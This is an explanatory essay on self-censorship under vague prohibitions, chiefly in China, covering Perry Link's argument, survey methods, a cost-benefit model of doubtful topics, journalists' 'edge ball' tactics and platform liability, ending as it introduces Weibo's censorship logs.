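# Self-Censorship by Firms and Researchers under Vague Prohibitions

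## What self-censorship under unclear rules is

Self-censorship is withholding one's own lawful or possibly lawful speech, research or products for fear of punishment. People can censor themselves under any kind of rule. Under a vague prohibition, whose wording does not let people tell in advance which acts it covers, they also cannot know how much they need to withhold. Much of the research concerns China, where the ruling Communist Party forbids broad categories of expression and leaves writers, scholars and internet companies to work out what falls inside them.

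In the summer of 2001, a young professor who studied the Tang dynasty (618–907) cancelled a research trip to China. Chinese police had recently arrested two visiting sociologists, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, as spies, accusing them of collecting classified "internal" documents. Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, describes the professor's decision in *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2002), an essay on ChinaFile. She did not think her topic would get her into trouble, but she had no idea what would. It could be her friends or her itinerary. Link guessed that a record number of overseas Chinese scholars cancelled trips that summer, but admitted that he had no statistics. The professor's is a single anonymous, second-hand case, so it shows that such cancellations happen but not how often.

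Perry Link's "The Anaconda in the Chandelier" compares censorship in China to a snake that hangs over a room and seldom moves, while the people underneath adjust their behavior to it. Link argues that officials keep their accusations vague on purpose, because a vague charge frightens more people than a clear one.

### Self-censorship and its neighbours

Scholars define self-censorship differently. *Self-censorship in academia*, a paper by Kováts and Rónay for the Council of Europe, limits the term to cases where a person faces no formal or institutional obstacles but deliberately withholds information or moderates her speech against her own preferences. Self-censorship under a vague prohibition is hard to classify this way, because a law exists but nobody can tell whether it forbids the speech. Including "possibly lawful" speech in the definition covers such cases. A historian who drops a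 chapter that might breach a secrecy rule has then censored herself, even if a court would have ruled against the chapter.

Cook and Heilmann's *Two Types of Self-censorship* distinguishes public self-censorship, in which people react to a public censorship regime, from private self-censorship, in which they suppress their own attitudes where a public censor is absent or irrelevant. In *Reputational Self-Censorship*, Chen (2021) studied the Chinese question-and-answer forum Zhihu and defined a form of self-censorship in which users hide political views because they fear that fellow citizens, not the state, will damage their reputations. Silence on a Chinese forum therefore doesn't, by itself, show that users feared the state.

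Anticipatory obedience is doing what one guesses a powerful authority wants before it has asked. It can take the form of keeping quiet or of actively doing something nobody ordered. The Wordorigins entry *anticipatory obedience* (2024) traces the phrase to theology. Handley Moule used it in 1898, in a study of the letter to the Colossians, for a believer who meets God's wishes as a devoted son meets a parent's. It had entered political writing by 1975. In 1980 Seweryn Bialer of Columbia University applied it to Stalin's officials, who started acts of terror on their own initiative because they guessed their bosses wanted this.

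Most people now know the phrase from the historian Timothy Snyder, whom some journalists have wrongly credited with coining it. His book *On Tyranny*, first published in 2017, begins with the advice not to obey in advance, and its main example is Austria in 1938. After the Austrian chancellor gave in to Hitler, local Nazis forced Jews to scrub the streets and stole their property, while neighbours who were not Nazis looked on with amusement or joined in the theft. Snyder argues that this taught the Nazi leadership what was possible, and he points to the emigration office that Adolf Eichmann set up in Vienna that August and to the pogrom across Germany in November. The order of events fits his claim, but the neighbours who stole may have acted out of greed rather than obedience, and the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

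The same doubt applies to more recent uses. In October 2024 American journalists applied the phrase to the owner of the Los Angeles Times, who had stopped his editorial staff from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. He had business interests that a vengeful Trump administration could damage, so fear is a plausible but unproven motive.

In delegated censorship, a company removes content that other people have published because the state holds the company responsible for it. The historian Ada Palmer uses the wider term middleman censorship in *Tools for Thinking About Censorship*, an essay on her blog, Ex Urbe. Her term includes publishers who pull a controversial title, and the American comics industry, which set up its own censoring body, the Comics Code Authority, in the 1950s under pressure from politicians. The First Amendment barred Congress from censoring comics directly. Palmer concludes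 that analysts should not separate state censorship from private censorship, since outside powers deliberately cultivate most self-censorship. She has a point about where suppression begins, but the difference between deleted and unwritten posts still matters for measurement, because only deleted posts leave a trace.

People also stay silent for reasons other than fear of the state. A writer who agrees with the authority withholds nothing. Link observed that Chinese scholars around 2000 wrote more favourably about the Party leadership than they had been inclined to in the 1980s, and he attributed this partly to government pressure and partly to changed views of China's place in the world. Others stay silent out of tact or ordinary prudence. *Self-censorship for democrats* recounts that many newspapers thought it irresponsible to reprint a Danish paper's cartoons of Muhammad, and that free-speech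 campaigners regarded such decisions as self-censorship. Readers could not tell from the printed page whether an editor had held back out of respect or fear.

Withholding information to protect other people is harder to classify. Link leaves his friends' names out of his essay so as not to expose them. He isn't acting out of fear for himself, but the state's threat makes the omission necessary, and he counts it as that threat reaching him through his friends. He also withholds the name of an investment firm that apologised to Chinese officials for an analyst's report, but he does so to avoid a lawsuit, which is ordinary legal caution about a private company.

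One can sort most of these cases by asking what the person would do without the threat of punishment. The writer who agrees with the Party would write the same article, and the tactful editor would still leave the cartoons out, but the Tang scholar would presumably get on the plane. The question can be hard to answer because a taboo observed for years comes to feel natural. Link noticed this in himself, and a person in that state may no longer know what she would otherwise have said.

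### Who issues content orders in China

Since 2014 the main authority over the Chinese internet has been the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which issues and enforces content rules and also regulates data security and privacy. Its 2020 provisions on online content distinguish "illegal" information, which platforms must not transmit, from "negative" information, which they must prevent and resist. Batke and Edelson's *Meatspace* describes how companies and police enforce the rules. The private companies that run the platforms do much of the deleting, and the government can suspend or close those that do too little. Police may invite individuals "to tea", an interrogation that can last hours and end with a signed pledge, and in harsher cases they detain people. Anyone who creates a chat group becomes responsible for removing undesirable content from it.

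City and county offices also try to censor posts but have little power to do so. Sociologists at the University of Macau found in a 2022 study, quoted by Batke and Edelson, that local staff reported posts one at a time through the same "Report" button any user can press. Some of the posts mocked a new mayor's clothes.

*In the name of stability* (Hladíková, 2021) describes a literary system with fewer formal controls than the former Eastern bloc had. Officials typically act against a work after it is published, and writers and editors weigh the risk beforehand. A manuscript may go unpublished without a censor ever having read it.

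### The written rule, the enforced limit and the authority's wishes

Over-compliance means giving up more than a rule requires, which is hard to measure when the rule is vague. A driver who does 80 where the limit is 100 is 20 below it. The CAC's list of illegal information doesn't allow that kind of calculation, because it includes content "harming the nation's honor and interests" and ends with anything else that laws or regulations prohibit. On the broadest reading, these clauses cover almost every critical post, so a company that deletes one has not gone beyond the text, but on the narrowest reading a great many deletions go beyond it. China's constitution is similarly unclear, since, as Link points out, it grants freedom of speech while its preamble makes Communist Party rule inviolable. Anyone who claims that a person or company went "beyond the stated prohibition" therefore has to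 specify which reading of the prohibition they mean.

One can measure an act against the written rule, the enforced limit, or the authority's wishes. The enforced limit is the point beyond which the authorities actually punish people, regardless of the written rule. The authority's wishes may be narrower or wider than both the rule and the enforced limit.

An example that Link discusses shows the difference between the written rule, the enforced limit and the authority's wishes. Suppose a rule forbids the collection of "internal materials", which are official documents of many kinds and levels, some of them sold openly in Chinese bookstores. A visiting scholar sees such a report in a shop and leaves it on the shelf. She has done exactly what the written rule requires. Relative to the enforced limit she has over-complied, because scholars inside and outside China routinely collect such documents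 and the police leave most of these scholars alone. Whether her choice matches the authority's wishes depends on things she cannot see. Whoever allowed the shop to sell the report presumably did not mind if she bought it. But Link suspects that such rules also give leaders an excuse to arrest whomever they like, and leaders who want that excuse have no particular wish about the report.

The scholar who cancelled her Tang trip, by contrast, gave up far more than any rule about documents required, and probably more than the enforced limit required, since Link mentions no arrest of a historian of that period. But she may not have gone further than the authorities wanted, if they were content to see overseas scholars nervous.

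The enforced limit is itself unclear. Batke and Edelson compare it to the enforcement of American speed limits: most drivers go a little over, few go at twice the limit, and police officers have wide discretion over whom to stop. Most people who break Chinese content rules never suffer for it, though any of them could. The limit is therefore more like a risk that grows with the offence than a fixed line. It also changes over time. For years, people in China who kept foreign social media accounts without posting could assume that the police would not bother them. In 2024, police began to question people who had merely followed a particular account on X. Someone who unfollowed that account in 2023 was over-complying with the limit enforced at the time, but a year later the same step would have looked sensible.

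Officials within the authority also want different things. A platform that deleted every joke about the mayor's clothes would please the mayor but delete more than Beijing wants. Batke and Edelson report that the central government may even see an advantage in leaving local grievances online, where citizens can vent without threatening the regime.

### Measuring speech that nobody published

Link gives two reasons why self-censorship is hard to measure. No scholar likes to admit to it, and much of it happens so privately that the scholar may not notice. Surveys face both problems. They can reach people who have never published and count how many say they have avoided a topic, but someone who is afraid to write may also be afraid to answer, and people who no longer notice the habit will sincerely deny it. Researchers sometimes look at "don't know" answers instead. If respondents give this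 answer much more often to questions about the government than to neutral questions of similar difficulty, some of them probably have an opinion they are not sharing.

A list experiment is a survey that hides each person's answer. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. People in one group read, say, three harmless statements and report how many they agree with, without revealing which. People in the other group read the same three plus a sensitive one. Since only chance separates the groups, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement:

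share who agree ≈ average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

If the averages are 2.4 and 1.8, about 60 per cent agree, but the researchers cannot tell which respondents do. They can identify a respondent who agrees with everything, because her count is four.

In China, the method finds opinions that direct questions miss. *Making the List*, by Nicholson and Huang, cites a 2019 experiment by Robinson and Tannenberg on an online sample, in which the share of participants who lacked confidence in the central government was 25 percentage points higher than the share who said so when asked directly. Nicholson and Huang's own experiments also found that Chinese respondents overstated their political trust. These results are good evidence that many people misreport their views to survey-takers, but weaker evidence about books and research, because telling a survey-taker something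 false is a different act from leaving an article unwritten. The 25-point gap also doesn't show whether respondents feared the police or, as in Chen's account, the people around them.

Documents provide more evidence about companies. Leaked government directives used to show some of what officials ordered, but Batke and Edelson warn that leaks have become rare and do not reveal what the companies then did. Jeffrey Knockel of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and others reverse-engineer blocklists, the companies' own lists of words that trigger deletion or review. In 2015, for instance, some platforms blocked terms connected with the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370. A blocklist is evidence of what a company stopped, but not of whether anybody had told it to. If a researcher also had a leaked order on the same subject, they could check whether the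 company had gone beyond its instructions. Neither kind of document records posts that users decided not to write.

Published punishments help show where the limit is in practice. A 2021 study quoted by Batke and Edelson found more reports of punished internet users in the first four months of 2019 than in any single year from 2014 to 2018, and concluded that the authorities were pressing harder on individuals. Part of the rise could come from officials publicising more cases to frighten people.

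Before-and-after comparisons come closest to measuring the posts that people decide not to write. In 2022 Chinese platforms began to display users' IP addresses, which indicate where a device connects to the internet, beside their profiles and comments. Batke and Edelson think this probably made people more cautious. To test this, a researcher could count the same users' posts on sensitive and harmless subjects in the months before and after the change. A fall only in posts on sensitive subjects would point to self-censorship, provided that the platforms had not begun to delete more at the same time and that the subjects had not dropped out of the news. The comparison would miss people who had already gone quiet before 2022, because it detects only changes.

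## Why an unclear rule can silence more than a clear one

### Link's case that vagueness is purposeful

Perry Link's ChinaFile essay argues that Communist Party leaders put their hold on power above every other goal, including economic growth. They therefore ban public opposition and crush any organisation they could not easily control. Link's example is qigong, a Chinese tradition of breathing exercises. In the 1980s the Party promoted it as a source of national pride and set up a national association. In the 1990s some qigong masters built their own organisations, and the government began to suppress the same exercises as an "evil cult". Because the exercises had not changed, a list of forbidden ones would not have warned anybody.

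Link argues that the Chinese Communist Party controls expression mainly through self-censorship, whereas Soviet officials issued handbooks of banned phrases. The Party backs this up with punishments that range from the loss of a job to prison and, in the worst case, execution. It can also cut critics abroad off from their families. Most people never suffer these punishments but fear them, and Link describes the fear as a dull wariness. He compares the censoring authorities to an anaconda in a chandelier, whose silent message, "You yourself decide", leaves people to judge what is safe to say.

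Link then lists four advantages that vagueness gives the authorities, one of which is that a vague accusation frightens more people. He imagines himself as a Chinese scholar in the United States who hears that the police have arrested the sociologist Gao Zhan but doesn't learn why. Because the reason could be almost anything, including something he does too, he pulls back. If he knew the reason, he could check his own work against it and would probably carry on. Link concludes that clarity is useful to a censor who wants to stop one specific kind of behaviour, while vagueness works better for intimidating a large group.

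Vagueness also makes each frightened person give up more kinds of conduct. Link's example is "spiritual pollution", a term of political abuse that nobody could define. In the 1980s the authorities punished some people with long hair and left others alone whose hair was just as long. A person who wanted to be safe didn't know whether hair was the problem, so instead of just getting a haircut, she had to be careful about everything.

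The other two advantages concern people the police have arrested or may want to arrest. When Li Shaomin, the other sociologist in the 2001 cases, asked his captors why they were holding him, they answered that he knew the reason. Police routinely claim that they already know everything and only want to test the prisoner's sincerity. Link thinks this is often a lie, and that a prisoner who has to guess at the charge may confess to things the police had never heard of. Vagueness also lets leaders target people arbitrarily. In Link's account, Chinese leaders need to look moral and law-abiding, so a leader who wants someone arrested for an unstated reason needs a legal pretext, such as the ban on collecting "internal" documents.

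The four advantages on Link's list can conflict. *Pressing Back*, Hassid's (2010) dissertation on Chinese journalists, applies the list to newspapers but leaves out the advantage concerning confessions, since it matters only once someone is in custody. Arbitrary targeting requires that people keep breaking the rule. If every scholar stopped collecting internal documents, the police would lose their pretext. A leader who mainly wants pretexts therefore gains little from general silence and may prefer a rule that people only partly obey.

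Link's weakest step is inferring from the advantages of vagueness that it is deliberate, because all four advantages would exist even if nobody had planned them. He supports this step with decades of the same practice and one exception. An American who had worked on *The Tiananmen Papers*, a published collection of internal documents about the 1989 massacre, asked why China had refused him a visa. An official wrote back that he could not help without a guarantee of "certain apologies" for the book. Link thinks the unusual precision shows that the officials wanted something specific, a public retreat by one of the book's supporters. This is only one letter, but it does show that officials can be specific when they want to be.

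### The arithmetic of a doubtful topic

An invented example helps show when Link's reasoning works. Suppose a writer can choose among 100 topics. The state forbids 5 of them and punishes everyone who publishes on a forbidden topic. Publishing an article is worth 1 to the writer whether or not she is punished, and punishment subtracts 50.

If she knows which 5 topics the state forbids, she drops those and publishes on the other 95. If she knows only that the 5 are among 40 topics she cannot tell apart, each of the 40 carries a risk of 5 in 40, or 12.5 per cent. The expected loss from publishing on any one of them is 12.5 per cent of 50, or 6.25, and the gain is only 1, so she drops all 40. She has over-complied by giving up 35 harmless articles along with the 5 forbidden ones, though she made no error of judgment.

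When punishments are mild, a vague rule deters less than a clear one. If the punishment is a loss of 5, the expected loss on each doubtful topic falls to 0.625. That is less than the gain of 1 from publishing, so the researcher publishes on all 40 topics, including the 5 forbidden ones. A clear rule with the same punishment would have stopped those 5, because a certain loss of 5 outweighs a gain of 1.

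The general condition is:

publish when risk of punishment × cost of punishment < gain from publishing

A censor can also make a rule too vague to deter a writer. Suppose the punishment is a loss of 15 and she gains 1 from publishing on each topic. If the 5 forbidden topics lie among 40, her expected loss on each is 1.875, so she drops all 40. If they could be any of 100 topics, the risk on each falls to 5 per cent and the expected loss to 0.75, so she publishes on all of them. With this punishment, the rule silences her only if the forbidden topics lie among fewer than 75.

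| What the writer knows | Cost of punishment | Expected cost per doubtful topic | Topics dropped | Harmless topics lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly which 5 are forbidden | 50 | 50 on each of the 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The 5 lie among 40 | 50 | 6.25 | 40 | 35 |
| The 5 lie among 40 | 15 | 1.875 | 40 | 35 |
| The 5 lie among 40 | 5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| The 5 could be any of the 100 | 15 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

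Link's claim that vagueness works better on a large group depends on a premise he also states, that the punishments are severe enough to deter people even when the risk is small.

Unlike the state in the example, no real state punishes every forbidden article. Hassid counted 30 Chinese journalists in prison out of more than 173,000 registered, or 0.017 per cent. The risk for a reporter who writes something that could land her in prison must be much higher, because most registered journalists never do. If the risk from a single article were only 0.017 per cent, the harm of prison would have to be more than 5,700 times her gain from publishing to deter her.

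Prison is also the least common of these risks. Much of a Chinese reporter's pay depends on how many of her stories are published, so a story that an editor rejects costs her money even if nobody punishes her. In 2005 a new editor-in-chief at the *China Youth Daily* tried to tie bonuses to how top officials received each article. Li Datong, an editor there, objected in a scathing letter that a month's salary might not cover the fine for annoying an official. The letter leaked, and the paper never put the plan into effect.

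People also act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) found in a survey experiment in Kazakhstan that perceived surveillance discouraged political expression. Many people would also give up more than the expected loss of 6.25 to avoid a one-in-eight chance of losing 50, especially if the loss is a prison term. This fear makes the vague rule silence more speech than expected losses alone would predict.

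Gains vary from one writer to another as well. A reporter who gains 7 from a story will publish it at an expected cost of 6.25, even if all her colleagues drop it. The condition counts only the writer's own gain. An exposé of unsafe vaccines may do little for a reporter's career but a great deal for the parents who read it, so the public can lose much more than she does when she drops it.

### Guessing the limit from other people's punishments

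Journalists do not treat all doubtful topics alike. They notice which colleagues get into trouble and talk about why. In *Amplifying Silence*, Stern and Hassid (2012) made this talk central to their explanation of self-censorship among Chinese journalists and lawyers. They wanted to explain what keeps most people in these two professions in line when administrative punishment, imprisonment and violence affect far fewer than 1 per cent of them.

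Part of their answer is the control parable, a cautionary story about someone who overstepped. *Week 13*, a page of notes from a 2023 course, quotes their definition of these parables as "stories about transgression that counsel caution and restrict political possibilities". The stories are speculative, and people in the profession usually make them up from what they have heard, although an ambiguous new regulation can also prompt them. They rarely appear online, because few people want to discuss a crackdown where the government is watching.

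Hassid describes an example of the kind of event that people have to interpret. In April 2003 police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a designer who was not carrying his temporary residence permit, and staff at the detention centre beat him to death. The *Southern Metropolis Daily* reported his death, newspapers across the country reprinted the article, and the government repealed the decades-old law that had authorised such centres. A few months later police raided the newspaper and detained its top editor and six other officials. The managing editor and one colleague went to prison for corruption, on weak evidence. Because the formal charge was corruption, other journalists could not learn from the verdicts what they were allowed to report.

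Many journalists concluded that local officials were retaliating for the Sun Zhigang article. But the paper had also exposed the government's cover-up of SARS, and a reporter at a sister paper believed that the order had come from the top of the provincial government. Depending on which explanation they heard, people might learn to avoid reporting on police brutality, to avoid reporting on epidemics, or to avoid embarrassing that province's leaders.

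In the example of the 100 topics, a parable changes the risk that people attach to each topic. Listeners who believe that the newspaper was punished for its SARS coverage will drop epidemics and may feel safer writing about the police. If nobody can agree on the reason, people will, like Link's scholar, drop everything that resembles the newspaper's work. Hassid notes that the stories often blame the victim, which could reassure a listener who thinks that she would have been more careful.

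On balance, though, the stories probably lead people to overestimate the danger, because an arrest gives people a story to tell and a sensitive article that causes no trouble rarely does. Stern and Hassid's account can explain how a few punishments might silence a profession, but not how much of the silence the stories cause, since some of the 99 per cent agree with the Party and others write what earns them their bonus.

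Uncertainty can also change who makes the decisions inside a newspaper. Hassid draws on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who argued in 1964 that people gain power over others when they can predict them but remain unpredictable themselves. Editors who cannot foresee the decisions of the Central Publicity Department, the Party body in charge of media censorship, come to depend on colleagues who can. Those colleagues are likely to be managers whom the department appointed or the paper's own content monitors, who have often worked for a propaganda office and tend to be the most cautious people on the staff.

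Hassid predicts from theory that vagueness shifts power inside the newsroom towards the people whom the censors trust most, but one of his examples complicates this. Hu Shuli, the crusading founder of the finance magazine *Caijing*, reputedly went to school with several top leaders, which gave her early news of policy shifts. Good information about the censors can help a bold editor too, though Hu was out of her job in 2009.

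### Edge ball

Chinese journalists call working close to the limit "playing edge ball" (*da cabianqiu*), after the table tennis shot that clips the edge of the table and still counts. Hassid found this mainly among what he calls advocate journalists, who see their job as advancing the nation rather than serving the Party or Western ideas of a free press. He estimates that they are a small but growing share of the profession. There are many topics the authorities have never expressly banned, so a reporter with good timing and some political cover can publish a story about local corruption and plausibly claim that she thought it was allowed, which she could not do if the topic were on a published list.

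The example of the 100 topics also shows why probing can be rational. The writer who faces 40 doubtful topics and a punishment of 50 would lose, on average, by publishing a single article on one of them. But if going unpunished would show her that the topic is safe, she risks an expected loss of 6.25 once for a seven-in-eight chance of a new subject she can keep writing about. The first article is then worth the risk if she expects to write more than six others on the same topic. Her colleagues also benefit, because they can follow her without having taken the risk, so each of them has a reason to wait for somebody else to go first.

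All this assumes that the limit stays fixed. Hassid reports that the Central Publicity Department changes its standards so often that a reporter may get into trouble for repeating a story its officials praised last week. Publishing one article safely therefore reveals little about whether the next will be safe. A moving limit is probably harder to probe, and so more silencing, than a fixed but hidden one.

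Repnikova's *Media Politics in China* (2017) offers the most developed case for the benefits of uncertainty, based on 120 interviews with journalists, experts and officials, mostly in China and some in Russia. She argues that scholars have documented uncertainty as a means of control but neglected it as an "enabling condition" for limited activism. She calls the relationship between critical journalists and central officials "guarded improvisation". Journalists reinterpret official policy to justify a story, and officials endorse, tolerate or stop it as circumstances change. Both sides want better government and usually target local officials. Journalists working this way exposed failures including the badly built schools that collapsed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and the milk-poisoning scandal of the same year.

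Repnikova chose most of her interviewees from outlets with a national reputation for investigative work, and she says that the majority of Chinese reporting still follows the propaganda model. Her interviews are good evidence of how probing works, but not of how common it is. They are also compatible with widespread self-censorship. If a story is worth 1 to most reporters and 7 to a few, a vague rule will silence the majority while the few keep reporting. Rachel Stern's *Environmental Litigation in China* (2013) describes the same split outside journalism. The leadership's mixed signals about pollution lawsuits encouraged some people, including a village doctor who fought a chemical plant for more than a decade, while others backed away.

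Much of the apparent disagreement between Link and Repnikova comes from what they compare vagueness with. Link compares it with a clear rule that forbids only a few things. Against that rule, vagueness suppresses a great deal of speech, and edge-ball tactics win back only part of it. But if the Party adopted a clear rule, it might forbid all 40 doubtful topics. Most writers would drop the 40 under either rule. The reporter with a story worth 7 would publish under the vague rule, with an expected penalty of 6.25, and keep quiet under the clear one, with a certain penalty of 50. Vagueness therefore leaves more room for speech than a clear and sweeping ban. Neither Link nor Repnikova can observe which clear rule China would otherwise have had.

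The limit may also be clearer to insiders than to outsiders. Hassid acknowledges that some subjects, such as Taiwanese independence and the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, are so plainly forbidden that journalists know to avoid them, and that the Central Publicity Department sends out briefings on which current topics are unacceptable. For *The Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals. They were inclined to tolerate criticism of the government's performance, such as failures in public services, and to block challenges to the Party's leading role. They were far more likely to censor a text that contained both. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that an experienced editor faces fewer than 40 doubtful topics. Even she faces some uncertainty, because an article criticizing the builder of a collapsed school can turn into criticism of the system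 that licensed him.

### Design or by-product

Hassid agrees with Link that the vagueness is probably deliberate, but he cautions that the Central Publicity Department's motives cannot be known for certain because, to his knowledge, nobody has explicitly studied its inner workings. China has discussed a general press law for decades without adopting one. Hassid's most direct evidence is an editor's account that a high-level official had wanted a proposed law rejected because with it journalists "would know everything". If the official said this, it is close to an admission that the vagueness is deliberate. But the account is second-hand, and the editor had lost his own job over a political story.

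Hassid also cites a 2006 draft law that proposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan, then about $12,000, for news outlets that reported "sudden events" without authorisation or with "serious consequences". Its drafters defined these consequences so broadly that they included events of only ordinary importance. In 2007 the department gave each print outlet 12 points and threatened to close any that lost them all, but journalists did not know how many points an outlet would lose for each offence. Hassid concedes that the reporters may have been badly informed, though even senior executives of state media reportedly had no details.

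The authorities also made every reporter reapply for a press card in 2004, and the new cards had no printed expiry date, so officials could recall them whenever they liked. These measures show that officials wanted discretion. They may not have intended to frighten people, but their discretion has much the same effect as if they had.

Taiwan is a looser comparison. Its authoritarian government of the late 1970s and 1980s regulated the press through formal procedures, which publishers exploited. One obtained three licences so that when the government suspended one magazine, he could publish under another. Hassid argues from this case that a Chinese-speaking authoritarian state could have clear rules, and that vagueness on the mainland was therefore a choice. The case does show that clear rules were possible, but not why the mainland lacked them, since the two governments differed in many other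 ways.

Stern and O'Brien (2012), in *Politics at the Boundary*, offer a different explanation, in which nobody has to plan the vagueness. They studied the Chinese state from the point of view of lawyers, journalists and leaders of non-governmental organisations who work near the limit of what it allows. These people met a few well-guarded forbidden zones and, outside them, officials who disagreed or had not decided what activism they could tolerate. One office encourages what another punishes, so people below receive mixed signals. Stern and O'Brien find it hard to determine whether the signals are deliberate, but they think the authorities benefit, since mixed signals contain dissent with little effort, bring in information and keep options open.

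A third possibility is that officials adjust the limit on purpose and its unclearness is a side effect. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) presents a formal model of a government that wants journalists to expose corrupt local officials but fears that too much bad news would reveal how widespread discontent is and set off an uprising. Under some conditions, the government's best policy is to permit investigative reporting on low-level officials and vary the amount with social tension.

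Suppose that each year the censors allow stories about misrule in up to 20 of 100 counties and block the rest. If readers see 12 such stories, they can infer that 12 counties are in trouble. If they see 20, they know only that at least 20 are, and people in an unhappy county can't tell how many others would join a revolt. The government still learns about 20 bad officials. The reporter with the twenty-first story has crossed the limit, although her story is no different from the twentieth. She cannot know the limit in advance, but nobody set out to frighten her. The government needs her colleagues to keep writing, so self-censorship on the scale that Link describes would hurt it.

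It is also possible that media policy needs no special explanation. Heilmann and Perry's *Embracing Uncertainty* describes Chinese policy-making in general as sharply different from the more bureaucratic and legalistic methods of many other large states. If officials leave themselves room to improvise in most fields, they probably do so in censorship too.

These explanations can each be partly true. Hassid himself writes that the party-state "stumbled upon" a strategy that works well, which would mean that it began by accident and leaders kept it once they saw its use. But if vagueness is a by-product of a divided state, it should shrink wherever a single office has full control of a subject. If it is designed to intimidate, it should persist even there, because the office would choose not to publish a clear rule. The 2007 points system fits design better, because the officials who invented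 the penalties could easily have published a list of them, but careless administration could produce the same result.

The best evidence would be a clear internal rule that officials deliberately kept from the people who had to obey it. Hassid reports something close to this in a footnote. In a 2009 talk, the political scientist Pierre Landry, then at Yale, said that his Chinese colleagues in survey research were barred from knowing in advance which topics might be acceptable, to keep them uncertain and conservative. The motive is Landry's interpretation, and his example concerns surveys rather than newspapers. But if the limits were unclear only because the state was divided, it would have no need to forbid people to learn them.

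Leaders' reactions to too much silence would also help show why they left a limit vague. If local reporting dried up and Beijing stopped hearing about corrupt officials, the government Lorentzen describes would loosen or clarify the limit to restore the reporting. A government that used vagueness mainly to intimidate would have less reason to do so, and a divided one might be unable to agree on a response. Researchers could look for such episodes in the record of crackdowns and relaxations, but they would also need records of internal discussions, because a relaxation can have many causes.

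## How Chinese internet companies turn unclear rules into deletions

When a rule is unclear, a Chinese internet company has to decide what to remove from the work of millions of people, whereas a journalist decides what to leave out of her own. The company needs instructions, software and staff, and some of these leave records that let researchers trace a rule from the law to a deleted post. The ban on rumours is useful to trace because it is old and can apply to almost any news event.

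### The ban on rumours

Regulations from 1997, reprinted in Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), forbade people to use the internet for "spreading rumors, destroying the order of society". The ban remains in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), which took effect in March 2020. The eighth of their 11 kinds of illegal information is "spreading rumors and disturbing the economic and social order". The provisions define a platform, a user and a producer of content, but not a rumour. They leave open whether a true report can be a rumour, and whether a false one that disturbs nobody counts.

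The same provisions list nine more kinds of content as merely undesirable. These include "improperly commenting on natural disasters, major accidents or other disasters", anything "tasteless, vulgar and kitsch", and whatever else has "an adverse impact on cyber ecology". An accurate comment on a train crash could therefore still count as improper.

A platform that discovers either kind must act on it at once, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Platforms must also keep undesirable content out of prominent places such as home pages and trending lists. In September 2025 regulators punished the news app Toutiao for showing such content on its main trending list and landing page, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully investigated and dealt with the case* (2025).

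Officials keep adding categories of banned activity. Rules for content creators that took effect on 1 September 2026 ban "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information", according to Zheng's *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (2026). Whether a blogger breaks this rule by listing a factory's real past accidents may depend on her motive, which the platform cannot see. Officials also apply the older word "vulgar" broadly. In August 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced penalties for livestreamers who had used lighting and staging to create an "ambiguous and eroticized atmosphere", according to Global Times' *China’s cyberspace regulator penalizes over 1,840 accounts for misconduct in group livestreaming* (2026).

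### What a company stands to lose

Article 49 of China's Cybersecurity Law, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires a company that discovers prohibited information in its users' posts to stop its transmission, delete it or otherwise dispose of it, and report it. A revision raised the penalties from 1 January 2026. The basic fine for failing to comply is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000), according to Jiang (2025) in *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision*. CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment*, a compliance guide, describes a middle tier of up to 2 million yuan for companies that refuse to correct the problem or whose case is serious. If the consequences are "particularly severe", the fine is 2 to 10 million yuan, and the authorities can close the service and fine the responsible employees up to 1 million yuan each. A company that doesn't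 know whether a post is illegal also can't know in advance how severe the authorities will judge its consequences to be.

Penalties can exceed even 10 million yuan. Guo (2026) reports in *Kuaishou Fined US$16.5 Million Over Pornographic Livestreaming* that the video platform Kuaishou had to pay 119.1 million yuan in February 2026. A cyberattack had reportedly flooded its livestreams with pornography the previous December, and regulators faulted the company for its weak systems and for letting the material spread. Batke and Edelson mention an earlier, more extreme case in which a court sentenced the chief executive of a video-streaming platform to 42 months in prison because the site carried too much pornography.

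Most encounters with the regulator end more mildly. In 2025 local branches of the Cyberspace Administration summoned representatives of 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). These totals include data security and personal information cases, so the number of fines over users' posts must be smaller.

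A low risk per post still matters more to a platform than to a writer, because the platform carries so many posts. Suppose each doubtful post has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing a penalty on the company. A user who writes one such post can almost ignore the risk. A platform that lets 10,000 of them through has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one penalty:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

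The platform also gains very little from any single post, though the post may matter a great deal to its writer. Delegated censorship therefore gives the decision to the party with less reason to risk leaving the post up. Higher fines make platforms even less willing to take that risk, and Chinese commentators present this as the purpose. Experts quoted by Huanqiu (2026), a Chinese news site, say the new penalties make platforms see that breaking the law costs far more than it earns. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, adds that responsibility now extends to individual employees, who will work more conscientiously as a result.

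### From an order to a deleted post

The best evidence of what happens inside a company comes from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. A former employee of its censorship department gave several hundred pages of internal logs to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom organisation. CPJ's *The business of censorship* describes these logs, which cover most of the department's orders from April 2011 to late 2014. Each log gives the instructions for one shift.

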